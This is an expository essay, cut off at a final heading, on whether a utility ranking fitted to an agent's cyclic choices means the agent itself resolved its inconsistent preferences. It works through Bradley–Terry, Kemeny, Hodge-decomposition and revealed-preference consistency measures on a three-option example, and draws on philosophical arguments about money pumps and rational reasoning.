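# Whether a utility function fitted to an agent's choices describes how the agent resolves its own inconsistent preferences

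## Preferences, cycles and fitted utilities: the basic ideas

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists, psychologists and people who study AI systems often fit one to an agent's recorded choices by finding the numbers that best account for them. They can do this even when the choices contradict one another. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between pairs of three options, A, B and C. It usually picks B over A and A over C, yet it picks C over B slightly more often than not. An analyst fits a model to these choices and reports that the ranking B, A, C predicts them best. A colleague concludes that the agent has settled on that ranking.

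The analyst's statement is about a model, and it can be true even if the agent keeps choosing in circles. The colleague's statement is about the agent, and it implies that the agent had conflicting preferences, that something in it changed, and that it will now stick to B when offered C. The analyst's own records, which show the agent still picking C over B, count against the colleague's claim.

### Preference, completeness and transitivity

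The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring A to B as judging A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Choice data record what an agent actually picked, often as the share of times it took one option over another. Most philosophers hold that an agent's preferences, in this sense, explain its choices. Revealed preference theory, a view popular among economists, treats preference as only the pattern of choices.

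Decision theorists usually ask two things of an agent's preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options: either it prefers one of them or it is indifferent. Transitivity requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle, in which the agent takes A over B, B over C and C over A, violates transitivity. (The agent above runs round the same loop in the other direction.)

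Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Yet if an experimenter forces a person to choose between the two, the person will pick one, and the recorded choice will look just like a preference. Some of the choices in a cycle may therefore be between options the agent has not ranked.

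A clear-headed person can also have cyclic preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a 1955 example of an academic choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher title when the salaries differ by only $500, and so prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But when they differ by $1,000, the academic prefers the higher salary, and so prefers assistant to full.

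Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are a mistake. Larry Temkin thinks that different features can matter most in different comparisons, so the resulting judgments need not be transitive. For example, speed might matter most when comparing two cars, and safety when comparing another two. John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, so judgments about what is better must be transitive too.

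Redescribing the options can also remove a cycle, as Daniel Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different options, there are four options in a consistent order, although Jack has not changed. Without some limit, redescription could make any set of choices look consistent. Broome's limit is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

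### From a ranking to numbers

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, there is a function u such that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent considers B at least as good as A. Conversely, if such a function exists, the preferences must be complete and transitive. One simple way to build u is to let u(A) be the number of options in the set that the agent considers A at least as good as.

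Hausman pictures the result as a list on lined paper. Jill writes the options she likes better on higher lines and puts ties on the same line. Her preferences are complete, so she can place every option, and transitive, so she never has to put one option on two lines. She can then number the lines however she likes, provided the numbers rise as she goes up the page. Three lines could be numbered 1, 2 and 3, or −40, 7 and 1,000. Mathematicians describe this freedom by calling the function unique up to any order-preserving change. Because the numbers represent only the order, it would be a mistake to explain Jill's choice of a banana over an apple by the banana's greater utility, which only means that the banana is on a higher line.

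If an agent's preferences form a cycle, any utilities an analyst assigns to the options must get at least one comparison wrong. For the agent at the start, u(B) would have to exceed u(A), u(A) would have to exceed u(C), and u(C) would have to exceed u(B), so u(B) would have to exceed itself. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, uses three pairwise choices of this kind as an example of data that no complete and transitive preference can explain.

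Utilities can represent more than the order of an agent's preferences if the agent also has preferences among lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, we adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds it exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which further conditions make an agent's preferences among lotteries match a ranking by expected utility. For an agent that meets them, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and only the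 zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

### Choices that vary

Real agents answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the record for the agent at the start gives the share of the time it chose each option. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choices, adopts Block and Marschak's convention that an agent considers A at least as good as B if it picks A over B at least half the time. By that convention, the agent at the start has a cycle, however small its majority for C over B.

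A random utility model attributes the variation to randomness in the utilities. In one common form, set out in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), each option has a fixed utility v and a random term ε that varies from one choice to the next. The agent takes whichever option has the higher total at that moment, so the probability that it picks A over B is the probability that v(A) + ε(A) is greater than v(B) + ε(B). The analyst sees only the choices and estimates v from them, and these estimates are the fitted utilities. Their fit is how well they reproduce the choices, and analysts usually measure it on choices they left out of the fitting. Different assumptions about ε give different models, including the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*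 (2025).

If the random terms are independent and all follow the same distribution, an option with a higher v has at least an even chance of being chosen over one with a lower v, so no values of v can produce a true majority cycle. Under such a model, the agent's slight majority for C over B must be a chance result that would disappear with more trials.

Other random utility models allow cycles. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* defines one in which a person, an animal or a language model has a transitive ranking at each moment, but draws it afresh from a fixed mixture of rankings. If the rankings B-A-C, A-C-B and C-B-A each come up a third of the time, then B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three. The choices form a cycle even though the agent's preferences are transitive at every moment.

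A mixture of transitive rankings can produce such a cycle only if the three shares around the loop add up to at least 1 and at most 2. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives this condition, applied to every trio of options, as both necessary and sufficient when there are no more than five options. Three shares of two-thirds add up to 2 and just meet the condition, but three shares of 90 percent add up to 2.7, so no such mixture can produce them.

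### The money pump

The usual argument that an agent should get rid of a cycle is that the cycle can cost it money. Suppose the agent starts with B and its preferences, not only its recorded choices, are cyclic. A dealer offers C for B, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The dealer then offers A for C, and the agent accepts again. Finally, the dealer offers B back for A and a small fee. If the fee is small enough, the agent pays it and has B again, but less money. The dealer can then repeat the trades. In Gustafsson's story, the dealer is a dean who charges $20 for each change of contract, so the academic ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

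The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) identifies two assumptions that the argument needs. The first is that the agent has preferences over combinations of goods and money. The second is that, however much the agent has already paid, it would always pay some further sum for each swap it prefers.

Foresight is a more serious difficulty. An agent that knows the dealer's whole plan can see that if it accepts A at the second step, it will pay to get B back at the last step and end up with B minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it takes C, stops trading and loses nothing.

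*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a pump in which the agent pays at the outset. The agent has B, and the dealer first offers to let it keep B and go home for a fee. If the agent refuses, the dealer will offer it A for B, and if it refuses that too, C for B. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers C to B. Foreseeing this, it would accept the middle offer because it prefers A to C. Its first choice is therefore between B minus the fee and A, and it pays because it prefers B by enough to justify the fee. It could have kept B for free by refusing every offer.

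In all these cases Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first trade to the last. The money pump is an argument that a cycle is costly. It doesn't explain how an agent might lose the cycle, or favour the order B, A, C over other consistent orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses pizza toppings as the options and a penny as the fee. Three toppings have at least six consistent orders, and any of them would save the penny.

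### Three questions about one ranking

The analyst and the colleague at the start ran together questions that need separate answers:

- Does a consistent ranking predict the agent's choices?
- Does something in the agent correspond to that ranking?
- Did the agent get there by resolving a conflict among its own preferences?

A utility function's fit to an agent's choices is direct evidence only of how well it predicts them. Yudkowsky gives an example in which the predictions are accurate but the agent may not have anything like the fitted function in mind. Robert, a hospital administrator, spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. His spending will look as though he put one consistent price on a life. But he may find the idea of such a price taboo and just move money around until he can see no way to save anyone else. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per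 life saved and nothing that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his spending equally well.

Hausman makes a similar argument against revealed preference theory. If someone's choices are consistent enough, a theorem shows that the person acts as if maximising a complete and transitive ranking. That ranking may not be the person's preference, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead. An analyst who built a ranking from his choice would put death above a life with her.

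Some philosophers do not require utilities to correspond to something in the mind. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts the view that utilities are psychologically real with the view that they merely represent preferences. He finds the psychological view better for describing agents and the representational view indispensable for telling them what to do. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural reading of preference even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. A behaviourist can reasonably set aside the question of what in the agent matches the ranking. But the colleague's statement would still need support, because "has settled" is a claim about the agent's past as well as its present.

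Even if an agent really has the ranking that its fitted utilities describe, it may not have reached that ranking by resolving a conflict. It may have preferred B to A and A to C all along, with noisy answers producing the apparent cycle. It may have had a real cycle until its owner retrained it. Or it may have noticed that its preferences clashed, revised one of them and kept to the revision. Only the last of these is an internal repair, meaning a lasting change that an agent makes in itself because its preferences conflict, and that removes the conflict. All three histories could leave an analyst with the same fitted utilities.

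The distinction matters for predictions about advanced AI because some of them rely on coherence arguments, which hold that agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they value and so will, or should, become consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that there is generally an incentive to become consistent, but adds that it may or may not change a particular system at a particular time. An analyst who assumed that a better-fitting ranking meant a system had resolved its own inconsistent preferences would wrongly conclude that the incentive had changed systems it had not affected.

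## How a fitting procedure turns a cycle into a ranking

An experimenter offers an agent each pair from three options, A, B and C, 100 times. The agent picks A over B 60 times, B over C 90 times and C over A 65 times. We assume these shares would stay the same in any number of further trials, so the cycle is not due to sampling error. Several standard methods can still produce a consistent ranking from these choices, but they do not all produce the same one.

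### Two models that cannot reproduce a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one number v, its fitted utility, and predicts choices from the difference between two of them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

Equal utilities give a prediction of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Language model developers commonly use the formula to turn people's judgements about pairs of answers into a reward score for training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula rules out cycles. It predicts more than 50 percent for A over B only if v(A) is greater than v(B), and three numbers cannot each be greater than the next in a loop, as the agent's majority choices would require.

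In a Thurstonian model, the utility of each option varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the draws are independent,

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, fit this version to the choices of language models. The separate spreads make it more flexible than Bradley–Terry, but they don't help with a cycle. Because the square root is always positive, a change in the spreads can move a prediction towards 50 percent or away from it, but never across. The prediction is above 50 percent exactly when μ(A) is greater than μ(B), and three means cannot form a loop either.

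The symmetry of the bell curve excludes the cycle. Suppose instead that A's utility is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine and C beats A five times in nine, although every draw is independent. So an analyst who adopts a Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian model has assumed, before looking at any choices, that the agent has no majority cycle. The fitted ranking will be transitive whatever the agent does, so only the size of the model's errors can be evidence for or against the assumption.

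### The best Bradley–Terry fit

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that would have made the recorded choices most probable. For Bradley–Terry, these are the utilities at which each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. B has 130 wins (40 against A and 90 against C), A has 95 and C has 75. If we set the average utility to zero, the only solution is about 0.41 for B, −0.07 for A and −0.35 for C, so the fitted ranking is B, A, C.

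| Choice | Agent's share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 38% |
| B over C | 90% | 68% |
| C over A | 65% | 43% |

The model predicts that the agent will choose B over A 62 percent of the time, B over C 68 percent of the time and A over C 57 percent of the time. These predictions reverse two of the agent's three majority choices.

All three predictions in the table are too low by the same 22 points, because the fitted model has to match each option's total wins. If it gives A too few wins against B, it must give A equally many extra wins against C, which means C gets too few against A. The same reasoning then applies to C and B, so the errors also form a cycle. They are large, too. On a log-likelihood scale where predicting 50 percent for every pair scores 0 and predicting the exact shares scores 100, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores 24.

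The ranking puts A above C, even though the agent chose C over A 65 times in 100, because C lost so heavily to B. If the agent had chosen B over C only 60 times, the totals would be 105 wins for C, 100 for B and 95 for A, and C would move from last place to first. The majority choice in each pair would still be the same, and so would all the agent's choices between A and C.

### Keeping as many of the choices as possible

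Kemeny's rule, which comes from the theory of voting, selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. If we count each of the agent's 300 choices as a vote, the six possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking | Choices it agrees with |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 195 |
| A, B, C | 185 |
| B, A, C | 165 |
| C, A, B | 135 |
| C, B, A | 115 |
| A, C, B | 105 |

The Kemeny rule gives the ranking B, C, A. It goes against the smallest majority, the 60–40 preference for A over B, and keeps the other two. The Bradley–Terry ranking comes third under this rule. Predictions from the Kemeny ranking would be right 65 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the Bradley–Terry ranking. Predicting the majority choice for each pair separately would be right 72 percent of the time, but no ranking can match that.

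Two standard procedures thus disagree about A and C on the same data. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) explains how far such disagreements can go by comparing Kemeny's rule with the Borda count. The Borda count orders options by their total wins, so it gives the same order as Bradley–Terry when the agent has faced every pair equally often. By a theorem of Saari and Merlin, the Borda count always ranks Kemeny's first option above Kemeny's last, and the same holds with the two rules exchanged. Otherwise, the two orders can differ in any way.

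If one option beats every other in head-to-head majorities, Kemeny's rule always puts it first, but the Borda count may not. The Borda count is easier to compute, however, because it needs only addition. Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the list of options grows. The number of possible rankings rises from six for three options to more than two quintillion for twenty. An analyst with a long list may therefore choose the Borda count for reasons unrelated to the agent.

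### Splitting the choices into a ranking and a loop

Jiang and colleagues also show how to measure how much of a record a ranking leaves out. In one version, the analyst first converts each split into log-odds by dividing one option's share by the other's and taking the natural logarithm. A 60–40 split becomes 0.41, 90–10 becomes 2.20 and 65–35 becomes 0.62.

Under a Bradley–Terry model, each of these log-odds would equal the gap between two utilities. The gaps from A to B to C and back to A would then add up to zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once. But the agent's log-odds around this loop add up to 3.22.

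The method then finds the scores whose gaps come closest to the log-odds, in the sense that the squared errors have the smallest possible sum. With three options and equal weights, this is easy to do by hand. Divide 3.22 into three equal parts of 1.07 and subtract one part from each link. The remainders add up to zero, so they are gaps between scores. (The figures are rounded.)

| Choice | Log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
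|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.67 | 1.07 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| C over A | 0.62 | −0.45 | 1.07 |

The consistent part gives scores of 0.60 for B, −0.07 for A and −0.53 for C, which again ranks them B, A, C. The cyclic part describes an agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each about 75 percent of the time. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole, of which the consistent part accounts for about 36 percent and the cyclic part for about 64 percent.

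Mathematicians call the consistent part a projection because, of all the patterns that a set of scores could produce, it is the closest to the data. The analyst gets it by subtracting the cycle from the data, but the agent's choices still contain the cycle.

The percentages also depend on how the analyst measures a preference. Jiang and colleagues list the plain difference between the two shares as another possible measure. On that measure, the three links are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.30, and the cyclic part accounts for 73 percent of the squared size instead of 64. The order stays the same, but the agent appears more inconsistent even though its choices have not changed.

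Jiang and colleagues say that the cyclic part need not be noise. A person who judges by several criteria can have real cycles, and when the cyclic part is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the ranking more informative than the cycle. They also warn that an analyst who checks only trios of options may miss a cycle. If the record lacks some pairs, every trio can be consistent even though a longer cycle exists, such as one through six options. This cannot happen when the record covers every pair, because consistent log-odds on every trio then guarantee that the whole record is consistent.

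Huang and colleagues keep the cyclic part. Their reward model adds a term to the difference between two answers' scores. This term assigns each answer a vector, and the angle between two vectors determines one answer's advantage over the other. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart give A an advantage over B, B the same advantage over C, and C the same advantage over A. With suitable weights, the model can reproduce the agent's 60, 90 and 65 percent exactly. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the combined model beat Bradley–Terry and a purely cyclic alternative, with a gain of 1.23 percent when built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The fit improved because the model could represent cycles, which no single list of utilities can do.

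### Measures of inconsistency in economics

Economists face the same problem with shopping records. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the basket bought. Afriat proved in 1967 that a continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good can account for all of a consumer's purchases exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the basket bought. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, note that real consumers often fail this test. Economists have therefore devised measures of how badly they fail.

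Afriat's own measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest share of each budget the analyst can keep while ignoring enough comparisons to remove the cycles. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two purchases. Put in dollars, a consumer spends $1 on basket X when basket Y would have cost 50 cents, and later spends $1 on Y when X would have cost 80 cents. These purchases contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once the analyst counts only baskets that cost less than 80 percent of what the consumer spent, because X then drops out of the second comparison, so the index is 0.8.

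Many economists would say that this consumer wasted 20 percent of their income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the consumer could have reached for less money, and that the goal cannot be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. If the goal was to own the two baskets, the waste would be 35 percent, because the consumer could have bought X at the second set of prices and Y at the first for $1.30 instead of $2. Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's more careful reading, which is that under some utility function the consumer could never have got a better basket while spending 20 percent less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) also says that the motivation for this widely used index is not always well understood.

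The index can also fail to reflect how stable an agent's preferences are. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between two personalities with opposite tastes, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Bob's preferences are far less stable, yet both score 0.8. In another example, the shopper with the less stable preferences gets the better score.

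A consumer can get a perfect score on Afriat's index and still be inconsistent. Chen and colleagues describe a consumer who buys four units of each of two goods for 12 when a basket of two and five units would have cost 9. At other prices, the consumer buys the basket of two and five for 12 when four of each would also have cost 12. These choices form a cycle, and no well-behaved utility function accounts for both. But any cut in the second budget, however small, removes the cycle, so Afriat's index measures no inefficiency. Chen and colleagues prove that any index that changes smoothly with the data must give some inconsistent consumers a perfect score. They also show that no utility function fits the consumer in their example best by Afriat's standard, because for any function, another fits better.

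Afriat's index does not apply to the agent choosing among A, B and C, because the agent faces no prices, but two other measures do. Houtman and Maks look for the fewest observations that can be discarded to make the rest consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester propose the swaps index in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. It counts how many better-ranked options the agent passed over in each choice, and finds the ranking that makes the average count smallest.

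When every menu has only two options, a choice that goes against a ranking passes over exactly one better option, so both measures give Kemeny's ranking B, C, A, with 105 of the 300 choices, or 35 percent, against it. On longer menus, the measures can differ. An agent that picks the worst of ten options passes over nine better ones, while one that picks the second best passes over one. The swaps index gives the first choice nine times the weight of the second, while the Houtman–Maks measure counts each as one observation to discard.

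Apesteguia and Ballester also consider an agent that has a true ranking but sometimes chooses against it. They prove that the swaps index recovers this ranking if, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. This condition holds for random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors, and for trembling-hand models, in which the agent sometimes picks an option by mistake. It can fail for agents that overlook good options.

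The guarantee does not cover the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares. That agent's majorities form a cycle, so no true ranking could meet the condition. The swaps index still returns B, C, A, but the theorem gives no reason to believe that this is the agent's true ranking.

The agent may have more than one preference. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) tries to distinguish mistakes in pursuing one preference from deliberately pursuing several, by keeping both the number of inferred preferences and the number of unexplained choices low. Both matter because an analyst with enough preferences can explain anything. For example, every choice the agent could make agrees with either the ranking A, B, C or the ranking C, B, A. But an agent that drew a ranking at random from a fixed mixture before each choice could not have produced this record, because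 the three shares around its cycle add up to 2.15 and the limit for such mixtures is 2. Random mistakes would not explain the excess, since they would pull the shares closer to 50 percent.

### Inconsistent choices or the wrong formula

A utility function can also fit badly because the analyst chose the wrong kind of function. In *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) show how to separate the misfit this causes from the misfit caused by inconsistent choices.

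The method starts from a particular utility function and goes through the consumer's purchases one at a time. For each purchase, it finds the smallest budget cut that would put every basket the function ranks above the chosen one out of reach. It then combines the cuts into one number, the misfit of that function. If the analyst may use any well-behaved utility function, the lowest misfit that can be approached equals an index due to Varian, which resembles Afriat's but allows a different cut for each purchase. This misfit is due to the consumer's choices, since no well-behaved function can remove it. If the analyst uses a formula with only a few parameters, the misfit may be larger, and the extra is due to the formula.

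Halevy and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues. Each person chose 50 times how to divide a budget between two securities, each of which paid out in a different one of two equally likely events. The formula's two parameters measure how much weight a person gives to the better outcome and how quickly extra money loses value.

| Subject | Total misfit | Due to inconsistent choices | Due to the formula |
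|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 13.22% | 0 | 13.22% |
| 209 | 5.63% | 2.88% | 2.75% |

Subject 320 was perfectly consistent and subject 209 violated the consistency condition 114 times, yet the formula fits subject 209 much better. An analyst who used fit alone to judge which of the two had coherent preferences would wrongly choose subject 209.

The fitted ranking depends on how misfit is measured as well as on the formula. In an experiment with 203 subjects, Halevy and colleagues fitted the same formula to each person's choices twice, measuring misfit first by budget cuts and then by the distance between the chosen and predicted baskets. They then offered each person pairs of options that the two fitted functions ranked in opposite orders. The function fitted by budget cuts predicted about 54 percent of these choices, and 62.5 percent among people whose fitted preferences implied some taste for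 risk. The original choices were compatible with two quite different rankings for the same person, and further choices were needed to show that one was somewhat better.

### What each procedure minimises

Every one of these procedures searches for the utilities or the ranking that make some quantity as small as possible.

| Procedure | Quantity minimised | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood | Improbability of the recorded choices | B, A, C |
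| Kemeny's rule | Number of choices that go against the ranking | B, C, A |
| Consistent part of the log-odds | Squared distance between log-odds and score gaps | B, A, C |
| Afriat's index | Uniform cut in budgets | Needs prices |
| Houtman and Maks | Number of observations discarded | B, C, A |
| Swaps index | Number of better-ranked options passed over | B, C, A |
| Halevy, Persitz and Zrill's misfit | Combined budget cuts within a chosen formula | Needs prices |

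The analyst calculates each quantity by comparing a whole record of choices with candidate rankings or utility functions. The agent only has to choose between two options at a time, without keeping the record or considering any candidate ranking, and it could go on choosing the same way if the analyst never ran the calculation. The record also gives no sign that the agent is trying to make any of these quantities smaller. For example, an agent working to reduce its disagreement with the ranking B, C, A would pick A over B less and less often, but this one keeps picking A 60 times in 100. Halevy and colleagues explicitly treat the utility function as an approximation to the data and use the budget cuts to measure how far off it is. They take no position on what caused the inconsistency.

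A measure of misfit can describe something in the agent if there is separate evidence of how the agent chooses. Chen and colleagues show how the measure can incorporate a particular cognitive limitation, such as a tendency to consider only some of the available options. The misfit then measures how much of that limitation we would have to assume to explain the choices.

Even then, the agent and the analyst are usually solving different problems. In one of the models covered by Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem, controlling its own choices has a cost for the agent. The agent maximises utility minus this cost, and so deliberately accepts some chance of picking the worse option. The swaps index recovers the agent's true ranking, but the agent would accept more swaps if the cost of control rose.

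## What it would take for the agent itself to resolve the inconsistency

An analyst can remove a cycle from a record of choices with arithmetic. To remove it from its own preferences, an agent would have to notice the cycle, want to be rid of it and be able to change what it prefers. Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' page on coherence arguments, lists roughly what must be true before the threat of loss will change an agent without outside help:

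- The agent can detect the conflict among its preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the agent to become consistent.
- The agent is in a position to alter its own preferences.

An agent can know each of its preferences and still not notice that they form a cycle, because noticing it requires considering several preferences together. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs to compare and 161,700 trios in which a cycle could occur. Grace adds that an agent's preferences may not be well defined or easy for it to inspect. Yudkowsky, who uses the money pump to argue for consistency, concedes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

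Even an agent that has noticed its cycle may do better not to resolve it. A dealer running a money pump has to know the agent's preferences and offer the right trades in the right order. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* doubt that the mere possibility of such a loss can make someone irrational, since only a person with full knowledge of the victim's mind could inflict it and it will almost certainly never happen. Grace thinks the pressure towards consistency may often be too weak to matter.

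Changing a preference may also be beyond the agent's control. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), John Broome doubts that people can acquire a preference simply by intending to have it. They can sometimes do it indirectly, and Broome's examples are hiring a hypnotist, following a programme of self-persuasion and, in science fiction, taking a pill. Dietrich and colleagues add the more ordinary example of someone who comes to want more luxury goods after deciding to browse in an expensive department store rather than a discount supermarket.

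### Whether a loss is a reason to change

Grace questions whether an agent that keeps losing money has a reason to reform. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with B and goes once round the money pump, it ends up with B and less money. But it regarded every trade as an improvement, so it is unclear why it should regret the overall result.

Grace considers an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Starting with one apple, the agent is willing to swap it for $2 and then buy another apple for $1, which leaves it with an apple and $1. It was indifferent to both swaps, so it values an apple the same as an apple and $1. It can repeat the swaps to gain any sum, or reverse them to lose any sum, and remain indifferent throughout. Its preferences therefore support the conclusion that it would do better with more consistent preferences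 and, equally, the conclusion that it would do better with less consistent ones.

An agent in a money pump prefers B to "B minus the fee" when it compares them directly, but it also directly compares A with B, B with C and C with A. To treat the lost fee as a sign that something is wrong with the cycle, it has to trust its preference for keeping money more than at least one of the preferences in the cycle. Most people do, which may be why they find the money pump persuasive. Grace has the impression that people become more consistent over time, and she notes that slightly inconsistent people do not seem to think they are indifferent between everything. She was looking for a version of the argument that would also apply to minds unlike ours.

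An agent might instead object to the conflict itself, regardless of its consequences. Philosophers disagree about whether inconsistency alone is a good reason to change one's preferences. Niko Kolodny asks why anyone should be consistent, since people normally form attitudes for other reasons. For example, we usually believe something because the evidence supports it, not because it fits our other beliefs. Some philosophers answer that consistency helps us to govern ourselves or makes us intelligible to other people. Others say that it needs no further justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no attempt to derive a reason for consistency from some other good has clearly escaped the objections.

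### Three places to break a cycle

Suppose the agent does decide to become consistent. Any of the six strict rankings of the three options would end its cycle.

| New ranking | Preferences kept | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C | C over A |
| B, C, A | B over C, C over A | A over B |
| C, A, B | C over A, A over B | B over C |
| A, C, B | A over B | B over C, C over A |
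| B, A, C | B over C | A over B, C over A |
| C, B, A | C over A | A over B, B over C |

If we allow ties, there are thirteen ways to rank the three options. The agent can break the cycle at any one of its three links, and consistency gives it no reason to pick one over another. To choose, it needs another view about the options, for instance that it misjudged C when comparing it with A. Dietrich and colleagues make this point about economists who want to correct other people's mistakes. A cycle shows that at least one preference has to change, but the economist still has to find out which preferences came from an error.

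Some rankings change more than others. An agent that reversed as few preferences as possible would choose one of the first three rows. It would never arrive at B, A, C, which is the ranking that the Bradley–Terry model fits to the agent with the 60, 90 and 65 percent shares. If that agent did repair its preferences with the least possible change, the analyst's ranking would be wrong about the result. (Grace expects that reformed agents usually end up close to where they started, but that is a prediction about agents and does not follow from consistency.)

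Reasoning from the preferences themselves does not resolve the inconsistency either. On Broome's account, a person reasons by calling some attitudes to mind and forming a new one that seems to follow from them. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A could reason from the first two preferences to a preference for A over C, but it would still have its old preference for C over A. It could just as well reason from the second and third to a preference for B over A, or from the third and first to a preference for C over B. If it drew all three conclusions, it would have contradictory preferences about every pair of options.

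The agent needs to lose a preference, and Broome thinks reasoning cannot do this because it starts from attitudes a person has and ends in another attitude, not in the absence of one. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring someone to satisfy a requirement that calls for a new preference, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C", but cannot by itself bring someone to satisfy one that rules out a preference, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, do not prefer C to A". Broome thinks automatic mental processes normally bring people to satisfy this second kind of requirement, though he says little about how those processes work.

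### A consistent state and the way into it

Broome and Kolodny also disagree about what rationality requires, which helps to separate claims about an agent's state of mind from claims about the processes the agent goes through. Broome thinks rationality mostly requires a person's attitudes at a given time to fit together. Kolodny thinks its requirements apply to processes, such as forming, keeping or dropping an attitude.

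A smoker who believes that she ought to quit but does not intend to could make her attitudes fit by deciding to quit or by ceasing to believe that she ought to. Both would satisfy a requirement on her state that forbids having the belief without the intention. But Kolodny and others think it is less rational to drop the belief merely because she lacks the intention than to form the intention because of the belief. To tell which she did, we would have to know how her attitudes changed. Wishful thinking is similar. The wish and the belief may both be unobjectionable, but it seems irrational for the wish to have produced the belief.

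A ban on cyclic preferences applies to the preferences an agent has at a given time, so a ranking that fits the agent's present choices is at best evidence that the agent satisfies the ban now. Resolving an inconsistency is different because it is a process the agent itself carries out over time.

An agent can resolve its inconsistency by a process that isn't rational in Kolodny's sense. Suppose the agent notices that its preferences form a cycle, tosses a coin to decide which one to reverse, and from then on actually has the new preference. Philosophers could criticise the method, but it would still be an internal repair, because the agent changed its own preference in response to the conflict and the change removed the conflict.

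### How Savage changed his mind

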